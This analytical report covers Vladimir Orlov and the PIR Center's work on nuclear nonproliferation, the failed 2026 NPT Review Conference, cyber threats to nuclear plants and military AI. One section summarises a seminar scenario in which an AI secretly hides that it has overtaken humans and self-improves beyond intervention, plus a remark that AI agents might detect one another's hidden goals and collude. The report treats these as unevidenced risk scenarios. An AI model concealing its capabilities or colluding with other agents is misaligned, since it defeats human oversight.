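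Orlov sounded tougher two years later, after Vladimir Putin announced changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine in September 2024. The doctrine sets out when Russia might use nuclear weapons. In *The usage of nuclear weapons should not be turned into a spectacle*, an interview with the Czech news outlet Lidovky, Orlov (2024) called the changes a signal that Russian restraint "is not unlimited". Asked whether Russia was lowering the threshold for nuclear use, he said, "Absolutely", and denied it was a bluff. He blamed Western countries for supplying Ukraine with long-range weapons and letting it fire them into Russia. Putin approved the new doctrine that November, so Orlov was right that the change was more than talk.

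He still described nuclear weapons as a last resort, and said that as far as he knew Russia had never planned to use them in Ukraine. He criticised commentators for trying to frighten people with nuclear weapons, among them Sergei Karaganov, a Russian political scientist who has argued for nuclear strikes. Orlov thought Russia was moving from being "maximally restrained" to "just restrained".

In both interviews, Orlov gave a similar account of what Russia was likely to do, but his comments on the purpose of a lower nuclear threshold are harder to reconcile. If limited nuclear use is impossible, as he said in 2022, a government that lowers its threshold is threatening to risk its own destruction over a smaller provocation. Western officials could reasonably doubt that it would take that risk. Orlov might reply, though he did not say this to Lidovky, that deterrence works this way, and that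 the other side holds back because nobody can be sure of keeping a crisis under control.

Orlov also did not return to the danger of misread information, which the new policy probably makes worse. He said Russia was describing only a general framework, not trying to define exactly when it would use nuclear weapons. He also argued that Russia could not treat attacks on the Ukrainian regions it had annexed differently from attacks on the rest of its territory, because its constitution includes those regions. Most countries regard them as Ukrainian, and the two armies were fighting over them every day. He conceded that this increased the nuclear risk.

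Someone can want to abolish nuclear weapons eventually and still think his country needs them now, and most governments with nuclear weapons claim to hold both views. The bigger difference is that Orlov was speaking for himself in Monterey, about why he taught, while with Lidovky he was explaining his government's policy to foreigners. He often said "we" for Russia and praised its leaders for acting with "the utmost responsibility".

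### Does a Review Conference need a final document?

At the seminar in June 2026, Orlov said that a final document is "not the litmus test" of whether a Review Conference has succeeded. He added that the most successful one, in 1995, made the treaty permanent without adopting a final document. Belousov likewise said that the lack of a document in 2026 was no tragedy. Igor Vishnevetsky, who was one of the delegation's leaders in 2022 and now sits on the PIR Center's advisory board, also saw little connection between a document and success.

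Orlov had been saying this for eleven years, so it was not simply an excuse for a bad result. In his 2015 report he wrote that whether a conference is cooperative or confrontational in spirit matters far more than its final document, and he gave the same example. He nevertheless called the 2015 conference a "fiasco" that had destroyed at least a decade of progress. The two judgements are compatible because the 2015 conference had gone badly by his own standard. The great powers had traded accusations, and a small minority had defeated a compromise that nearly everyone else wanted.

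He made the full case in *Nonproliferation Hockey League*, a chapter in the PIR Center's second *Security Index Yearbook*. He wrote it with Sergey Semenov, a graduate of the double degree programme with whom he had already edited a book. The title refers to a Soviet sports commentator's complaint about dirty play, "we don't need that kind of hockey". Orlov and Semenov conclude that the world needs Review Conferences even if they keep ending in deadlock. They argue that a conference's purpose under the treaty is to review how the NPT is working, which it can do without an agreed text. It lets governments compare positions and confirm that they still want the treaty, "even if only at the lowest common denominator".

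They also point out that the treaty still works. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2010, when a review conference last agreed on a final document. Inspections and export controls continue, and countries still get access to civil nuclear technology. This is probably their strongest argument, although fifteen years is a short time in nuclear politics. North Korea tested its first bomb only six years after the successful conference of 2000.

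The authors are not complacent, however. They write that the regime is sinking into a real crisis, and they give five causes:

- The five nuclear powers have split into a Russian-Chinese pair and a Western trio.
- More and more countries without nuclear weapons reject nuclear deterrence altogether, and many support the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons.
- Governments use nonproliferation as a pretext for other aims, as in Iraq in 2003 and in the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.
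- Western countries obstruct Russian and Chinese nuclear energy companies with sanctions and visa refusals.
- Some American allies may not own nuclear weapons but "can touch them", because they train to use American ones.

The third point is the most troubling. According to the chapter, the lesson of the attacks on Iran for countries close to having a bomb is to finish it quickly, since only nuclear deterrence would have protected them. Many Western specialists also worry that countries will draw this lesson.

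On most disputes, though, Orlov and Semenov follow the Russian government's line, sometimes in cruder language than a diplomat would use. They call Ukraine's government a "Nazi regime". They want official recognition that North Korea has left the NPT and is no longer bound by it, an odd aim for nonproliferation specialists. They blame the 2022 conference's failure on a "hysterical Euro-Atlantic minority". Flatoff and Kimball give a simpler explanation, that Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

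Orlov has also hardened his tone towards countries that want to ban nuclear weapons. In 2015 he thought a ban would erode the NPT, but wrote that Russia should talk to the ban's supporters and that nobody should ridicule them. The chapter calls them "anti-nuclear radicals" who can be useful when they criticise NATO. In 2015 he also suggested measures to stop nuclear powers from stationing weapons outside their borders. Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving some to Belarus, but when the chapter complains about countries that "can touch" nuclear weapons, it covers only the West and its partners.

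#### The 2026 conference

Orlov and Semenov had correctly predicted a battle, with Iran and Zaporizhzhia among the main subjects. The conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without a final document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. The worst dispute was over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the draft forward for adoption.

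Russia got much of what it wanted from the text. In the last round Viet dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on nuclear safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because the Russians objected. All five nuclear powers worked to weaken the section on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version of that section no longer mentioned keeping nuclear weapons under human control or a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals.

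At the closing meeting, the Russian delegate regretted the lack of agreement but said that the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty, as Orlov and Semenov would have argued. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force, but that its members had to take three failures in a row "very seriously".

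Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was harsher, writing in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the treaty's foundation was cracking from "inattention, intransigence, and ineptitude". Russia and the United States have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972, and he thinks none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be keeping its promise to disarm.

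Kimball's criticism supports part of Orlov's argument. Kimball thought the draft was very modest and contained no specific or time-bound commitments on disarmament, so adopting it would not have shown that the treaty was healthy. The two also agree that the regime is in crisis, and differ mostly over who is responsible. Orlov and Semenov blame the West for nearly everything, while Kimball blames Washington for much of the deadlock over Iran but holds all five powers, including Russia, responsible for the lack of progress on disarmament.

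Orlov's comparison with 1995 is weaker because that conference took decisions, even though it had no final document. Members extended the treaty permanently without a vote, as part of a package that included new rules for reviewing it and the call for a weapons-free zone in the Middle East. In a comment printed in the chapter, Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister, calls the extension "a big mistake" because renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time would have kept its members under pressure.

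In 2026 the members agreed on little more than when to meet again. On the last day, the United States, with Japan's support, proposed taking the paragraphs on improving the review process out of the draft and adopting them separately, which would have produced a small decision like those of 1995. United Nations officials recorded that Russia rejected the proposal and that China objected to picking out parts of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on the proposal either.

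## How new technologies and AI entered the PIR Center's work

The PIR Center was publishing on new technologies long before it had a programme for them. Its undated web page, *International Information Security, Cyber Threats, and Impact of Emerging Technologies*, begins with a 2001 book on information threats to national and international security, edited by A. V. Fedorov and V. N. Tsygichko. In 2005 the centre published a book by General Evstafiev on drones, covering their history, their uses and the danger of their spread.

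On the page, the PIR Center also says that its authors were among the first in Russia to describe technologies that could affect international security, and that its drone book was the first to show how much the subject mattered to Russia. It says its researcher Vadim Kozyulin was the first Russian to classify hypersonic vehicles by purpose and flight mode, in 2019. It cites no outside source for these claims. The first is vague enough to be true, although Russian diplomats had brought information security to the UN General Assembly in 1998, three years before the centre's 2001 book. The drone book looks more far-sighted, since few armies had armed drones in 2005.

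### Cyber attacks on nuclear plants

Orlov's best-known contribution to this work is a report he gave in 2016 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, on how vulnerable nuclear infrastructure was to cyber attacks. The PIR Center is the only source for the report and describes him as its director at the time, though he had given up that post in April 2015. The World Economic Forum confirms that he sat on its council on nuclear security, so he had a reason to speak there.

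His argument probably resembled the one in the PIR Center's *Cybersecurity of Civil Nuclear Facilities* (2016), a memo the centre prepared for the same council that June. According to the memo, nuclear plants are hard to defend because they are complicated. More than 300 companies may supply the hardware and software for one plant, and each reactor unit has over 10,000 sensors, detectors and actuators. Nobody can check every component for hidden functions, so the operator has to trust its suppliers, many of them foreign.

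From public reports, the memo counted at least 14 serious incidents at civil nuclear facilities in 25 years. The true number is probably higher, because operators seldom disclose them. It examined four:

- a worm that infected the Davis-Besse plant in the United States in 2003;
- Stuxnet and related programs, which attackers used against Iran's nuclear facilities;
- spying and blackmail against South Korea's nuclear operator in December 2014;
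- a worm at the Gundremmingen plant in Germany in April 2016.

The memo warned that malicious code can remain a threat after the operation it was written for. Other attackers had adapted the tools used against Iran, and one version had reached a Russian nuclear plant without doing damage. The centre wanted suppliers to give operators the source code of critical components, and designers to plan for cyber attacks from the start. It also proposed that a UN group of government experts adopt a voluntary rule against state attacks on civil nuclear facilities. It did not expect a binding treaty soon, partly because it is hard to prove who launched an attack.

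The memo has no named author. Oleg Demidov, a consultant at the centre, probably did much of the technical work, since he discussed the same four cases that December in Russia Confidential's *Cyber Attackers Knocking on Nuclear Door in Civil Realm*. Orlov's contribution seems to have been taking the subject to Davos.

### The 2016 conference

On 29 September 2016 the PIR Center and the Diplomatic Academy, where Orlov then worked, held a conference in Moscow on new technologies and global security. More than 130 experts came, according to Russia Confidential's *Повестка XXI века* (2016), a Russian-language report for members of Orlov's Trialogue Club. They discussed weapons in space, nuclear security, autonomous weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

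In the nuclear session, Orlov warned of cyber attacks on nuclear sites and of a race to build long-range conventional weapons, including hypersonic ones. He proposed that the United States and NATO resume talks with Russia on missile defence, and that Washington withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe faster. He also called for all nuclear powers to publish documents on their arsenals, for more states to ratify the nuclear test ban, and for the main countries involved to hold a conference on hypersonic weapons. He was still thinking as a nuclear arms control specialist, since only the conference had much to do with new technology and none of the measures dealt with cyber attacks.

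The session on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, was more of a departure. Russia Confidential called it the first international discussion of the subject on a Russian platform. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns to ban such weapons, lists its statement to the conference among its documents. This confirms that the campaign took part, but not that the session was the first of its kind.

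The speakers disagreed about whether there was anything to regulate. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Andrei Grebenshchikov of the Russian Foreign Ministry said that no working examples existed, that civilian research was hard to separate from military research, and that existing law might be enough. A legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross replied that some autonomous weapons already existed. Albert Efimov, who ran a robotics centre at the Skolkovo technology foundation, said that nobody would create artificial intelligence in the foreseeable future and that electronic jamming would easily defeat any autonomous system.

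Kozyulin suggested that Russia might do better to propose limits itself in areas where its arms industry was behind the West's. He had in mind swarms of autonomous weapons, teams of humans and machines, and the military use of big data. His advice differed from the ministry's policy, which was to keep the talks informal and settle definitions first.

### Vadim Kozyulin's programme

Like Orlov, Kozyulin graduated from MGIMO in 1990 and went on to work for the *Moscow News*. He joined the newspaper's department of exclusive information after a spell at the Foreign Ministry. He moved to the PIR Center in 1994, according to the author's note it printed with his 2019 paper. He specialised in the arms trade and wrote his dissertation on military cooperation in Central Asia. Carnegie Corporation of New York credits him with launching the centre's programme on emerging weapons technology, and cites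 him as an example of a specialist who learned a new field there.

The centre dates its work on autonomous weapons to early 2016. That year Kozyulin and Efimov wrote an article on fighting machines for issue 116 of the PIR Center's journal, *Security Index*, and took its title from a Soviet tank crews' march. By 2019 the summer school was also teaching the subject, and a Brazilian student told Carnegie Corporation of New York that she had not expected to learn about artificial intelligence there.

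Kozyulin also joined the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an independent group of experts. In *PIR-25*, an essay for the PIR Center's 25th anniversary, he says he was the panel's only member from Russia. The centre's timeline puts his membership in 2020–2022, but the note with his 2019 paper already mentions it, so he must have joined earlier. He helped prepare the panel's final report in 2022. In 2023 he and Yulia Tseshkovskaya, now a member of the PIR Center's advisory board, joined another expert group, the International AI Weapons Dialogue.

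### How automation could start a war

Kozyulin set out his main argument in the 2019 paper, a short Russian-language analysis of military AI and a new arms race. He divided the threats into three groups.

One problem is the loss of meaningful human control over weapons. Kozyulin thought this was the only one the public had noticed. Governments were discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons.

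Another risk is damage to strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Nuclear powers hide missiles on submarines so that some will survive a surprise attack. Kozyulin expected autonomous craft to make objects in the oceans easier to detect, and eventually to find and follow these submarines. A government that feared losing them would have more reason to fire early in a crisis or to build more missiles in peacetime.

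He called the last group outsourcing, meaning the handover of intelligence, communications and command work to software. This is the most original part of the paper, and it describes a gradual process. AI begins as an assistant that collects and sorts information. Because it does this quickly, commanders have less time to assess a situation and respond. The software then starts to draft possible responses, and people choose among them. They depend on the program to present its results in a form they can understand, which is itself a technical problem. In the end the human becomes "a hindrance, a brake", and the armed forces come under pressure to automate the decision as well.

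Kozyulin saw a sign of this in an American proposal for an automatic nuclear launch system. It would have resembled Perimeter, the Soviet system that Western writers call Dead Hand. Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

In the anniversary essay, he compared all this with 1914. He wrote that some researchers think the telegraph, railways, conscription and mobilisation plans pushed Europe into the First World War. Once one army began to move by timetable, its neighbours could not safely wait to learn its intentions. Automated warning and planning might also turn a local clash into a large war before anyone had decided to fight one. He also wrote in the essay that a major war has become almost impossible, because it would do irreparable damage and countries depend on one another so much. These claims are consistent only if he meant that no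 government would choose such a war, but several might enter one without intending to.

Some Americans had similar fears. In *Strategic (In)security* (2020), which the PIR Center published and Kozyulin reviewed, the retired general Peter Zwack wrote that a glitch in a weapon or sensor was probably more dangerous than a deliberate decision to attack. But his co-author Margaret Kosal, a scholar at Georgia Tech, called AI's effect on strategic stability speculative and thought the difficulties of controlling the technology were mainly political.

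Her point exposes a weakness in Kozyulin's paper, which often treats the outcome as inevitable. He wrote of a "technological dictatorship" in which each invention has to be put to military use. But governments can refuse, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was only a statement, and Kozyulin could answer that the 2026 NPT conference dropped a reference to human control from its last draft.

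He was also pessimistic about winning the race. Russia's whole defence budget was about 48 billion dollars, he wrote, while the United States spent nearly 90 billion on military research and development alone. But he did not think the leader would be safe, because no country could repeat the position of 1945, when only one had the bomb, and a weak state could still do enormous damage with cyber attacks.

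He saw no forum capable of stopping the process, so he hoped for a leader like Jawaharlal Nehru, who called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had no nuclear weapons. Nine years later a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis helped Nehru's cause, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was much easier to detect than a change in another army's software would be.

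### Who answers for the killing

Kozyulin could draw on real wars in *Hacking the Future*, his PIR Center chapter in the second *Security Index Yearbook*. He begins with the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, killing 12 people and injuring about 3,000, and treats them as a case of hacked civilian electronics. But he also says that someone had put explosives inside the pagers during production, which makes them closer to booby traps than to AI.

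Kozyulin's second case, Gaza, is more relevant. He writes that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to score most of the territory's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked up to 37,000 people as possible targets. Another program, Gospel, analysed locations and movements and recommended what to strike. Kozyulin says the two systems allowed decisions within 20 seconds and misidentified people in 10 per cent of cases. He takes these figures from secondary reports, and the Israeli army has disputed such accounts of how it chooses targets. If the figures are roughly right, Gaza is a good example of his 2019 prediction that a person would still be formally in charge but would be too hurried to judge.

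The chapter also covers COMPASS, an American programme to forecast an enemy's intentions, and the danger that a learning system will gradually widen its criteria for what counts as a target. All its main military examples are Israeli or American. The chapter does not examine how Russia has used AI in Ukraine, a large omission in a Russian study of AI in current wars.

According to Kozyulin, Russia supports human control of weapons but considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. It opposes any new binding agreement or moratorium on autonomous weapons, and wants to discuss them only in the expert group under the conventional weapons convention. That group adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019 but remains divided over whether to ban such weapons or regulate them. The Netherlands and South Korea have held separate summits on military AI. Russia, which he says was not invited, objects to such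 initiatives.

Near the end, Kozyulin suggests creating international bodies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit AI and check whether algorithms comply with humanitarian law. The agency can inspect nuclear sites because governments have signed binding agreements to let it in. A similar body for military AI would presumably need the kind of agreement that Russia rejects under the policy he has just described, but he does not mention this conflict.

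He returned to the question of blame at a seminar on 2 April 2026. He said that AI, being "merely a tool", does not kill people and that responsibility "lies solely with humans", such as a communications operator or an IT specialist. The PIR Center's *Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he also considered a ban on autonomous weapons impossible and thought they could comply with humanitarian law.

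Insisting on human responsibility makes sense, because otherwise a commander could blame the machine for a massacre. But Kozyulin also told the seminar that people had begun to carry out commands issued by AI. An operator who has 20 seconds to approve a target and cannot see how the program chose it is easy to scapegoat. The officers who set the rules should bear more of the responsibility, and Kozyulin does blame the people who set a system's parameters in his chapter. Supporters of a ban could agree with everything he said about responsibility and still conclude that nobody should deploy a weapon its operator cannot really control.

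Tseshkovskaya, who was there as a commentator, came close to contradicting his description of AI as "merely a tool". She said AI could mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that expressing all human values in terms a machine could use was extremely difficult. In her view, the more autonomous and intelligent a system becomes, the more cleverly it gets around restrictions.

### Yulia Tseshkovskaya on loss of control

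A few months earlier, Tseshkovskaya, head of marketing at the driverless-truck maker Evocargo, had made her own case at a seminar for the PIR Center and MGIMO. The centre reported the seminar on 3 December in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). Her subject was a machine that takes control from everyone, while Kozyulin's was armies that hand too much to machines.

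She described three stages of AI: narrow systems that do particular tasks, general AI with abilities comparable to a person's, and superintelligence that might surpass humanity as a whole. She said the change from narrow to general AI could happen covertly, because a system that realised it had overtaken humans might hide the fact. It would then train itself, with each version better at making the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. By the time people noticed, it might be too late to intervene.

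This was a scenario, and the centre's report gives no evidence from her that it will happen. The system would have to understand its own position, have a reason to hide it, and be able to improve itself without its developers noticing. Her more general concerns, which need fewer assumptions, were that AI systems make decisions in ways people cannot easily inspect, may misinterpret the goals people give them, and may adopt intermediate goals that conflict with human values. She said that AI alignment, the problem of making these systems pursue the goals and values people intend, remained unsolved.

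The students, most of them from the MGIMO master's programme, pressed her for details. Herman Selyavin asked about terrorists who might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. She said the danger was serious, and that international bodies were working on proposals to restrict specialised biological models and tighten access to them. She thought the main obstacle was that large technology companies did not want strict regulation.

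Sergey Shashinov asked whether several AI agents could restrain one another and so prevent any single superintelligence from dominating. In reply, Tseshkovskaya cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. He thinks this would fail because the agents might detect one another's hidden goals when people could not, and then cooperate. This is a real objection to relying on competing agents, but it does not show that they would always have reason to collude.

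Another student, Li Min, asked about AI in military command. Tseshkovskaya thought AI was unlikely to replace officers completely in the coming decades, and said Russia was still working on basic technology and computing capacity. She also said that states which built AI thoroughly into government and defence would gain a major strategic advantage. The prospect of that advantage could lead states to take the risks she had just described.

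### What Orlov himself has said

Kozyulin and Tseshkovskaya made these arguments. Orlov founded the institute that published them, edits the Yearbook and has brought many of the experts together, but his own recorded remarks on AI are few and short.

Orlov said the most about new technologies in early 2017, when he was a member of the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The board discussed AI in Geneva that January. Kim (2017), writing for the UN disarmament office, reports the board's view that humanitarian law should prevail however armies use AI. In a Russian-language PIR Center press release (2017), Orlov said that new technologies were moving from the edge to the centre of the Secretary-General's attention, and that the bureaucratic machinery of multilateral diplomacy could not keep up. He found the talk by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns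 against autonomous weapons, among the most memorable of the session. The release does not record whether Orlov agreed with Russell about what to do.

In 2020 Orlov wrote the introduction to the essays by Zwack and Kosal. He repeated a point from the seminar that led to the essays, that the situation resembled the early Cold War, when armed forces were adopting new technology with little idea of how politicians could control it. Orlov, who had spent 25 years on nuclear treaties, agreed with Kosal that governments should build on traditional arms control but not limit themselves to it.

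In his more recent introduction to the PIR Center's second Yearbook, Orlov writes that AI and other advanced technologies are reshaping international security, "one might say, in real time". He gives this as a reason why the volume covers them in much more depth than the first did, in Kozyulin's chapter and in those on space, information security and arms control. Introducing Kozyulin's chapter, he asks whether AI will be tamed and whether it is really such a good tool for war, and leaves both questions to Kozyulin.

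In the PIR Center's *Interview with Dr. Vladimir Orlov* (2023), Orlov worries that misread information could lead to nuclear war. This comes close to Kozyulin's argument, but Orlov does not mention AI when he raises it. Web searches found no fuller statement in his other interviews, his *Kommersant* column or his Telegram channel, although search engines cover Telegram poorly and he may have written something there.

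Orlov's biography, which the PIR Center updated in March 2026, lists five areas of expertise: Russian foreign and security policy, nuclear nonproliferation, relations with the United States, the BRICS countries' work on security, and nuclear issues in the Middle East. It does not list AI or cyber security.
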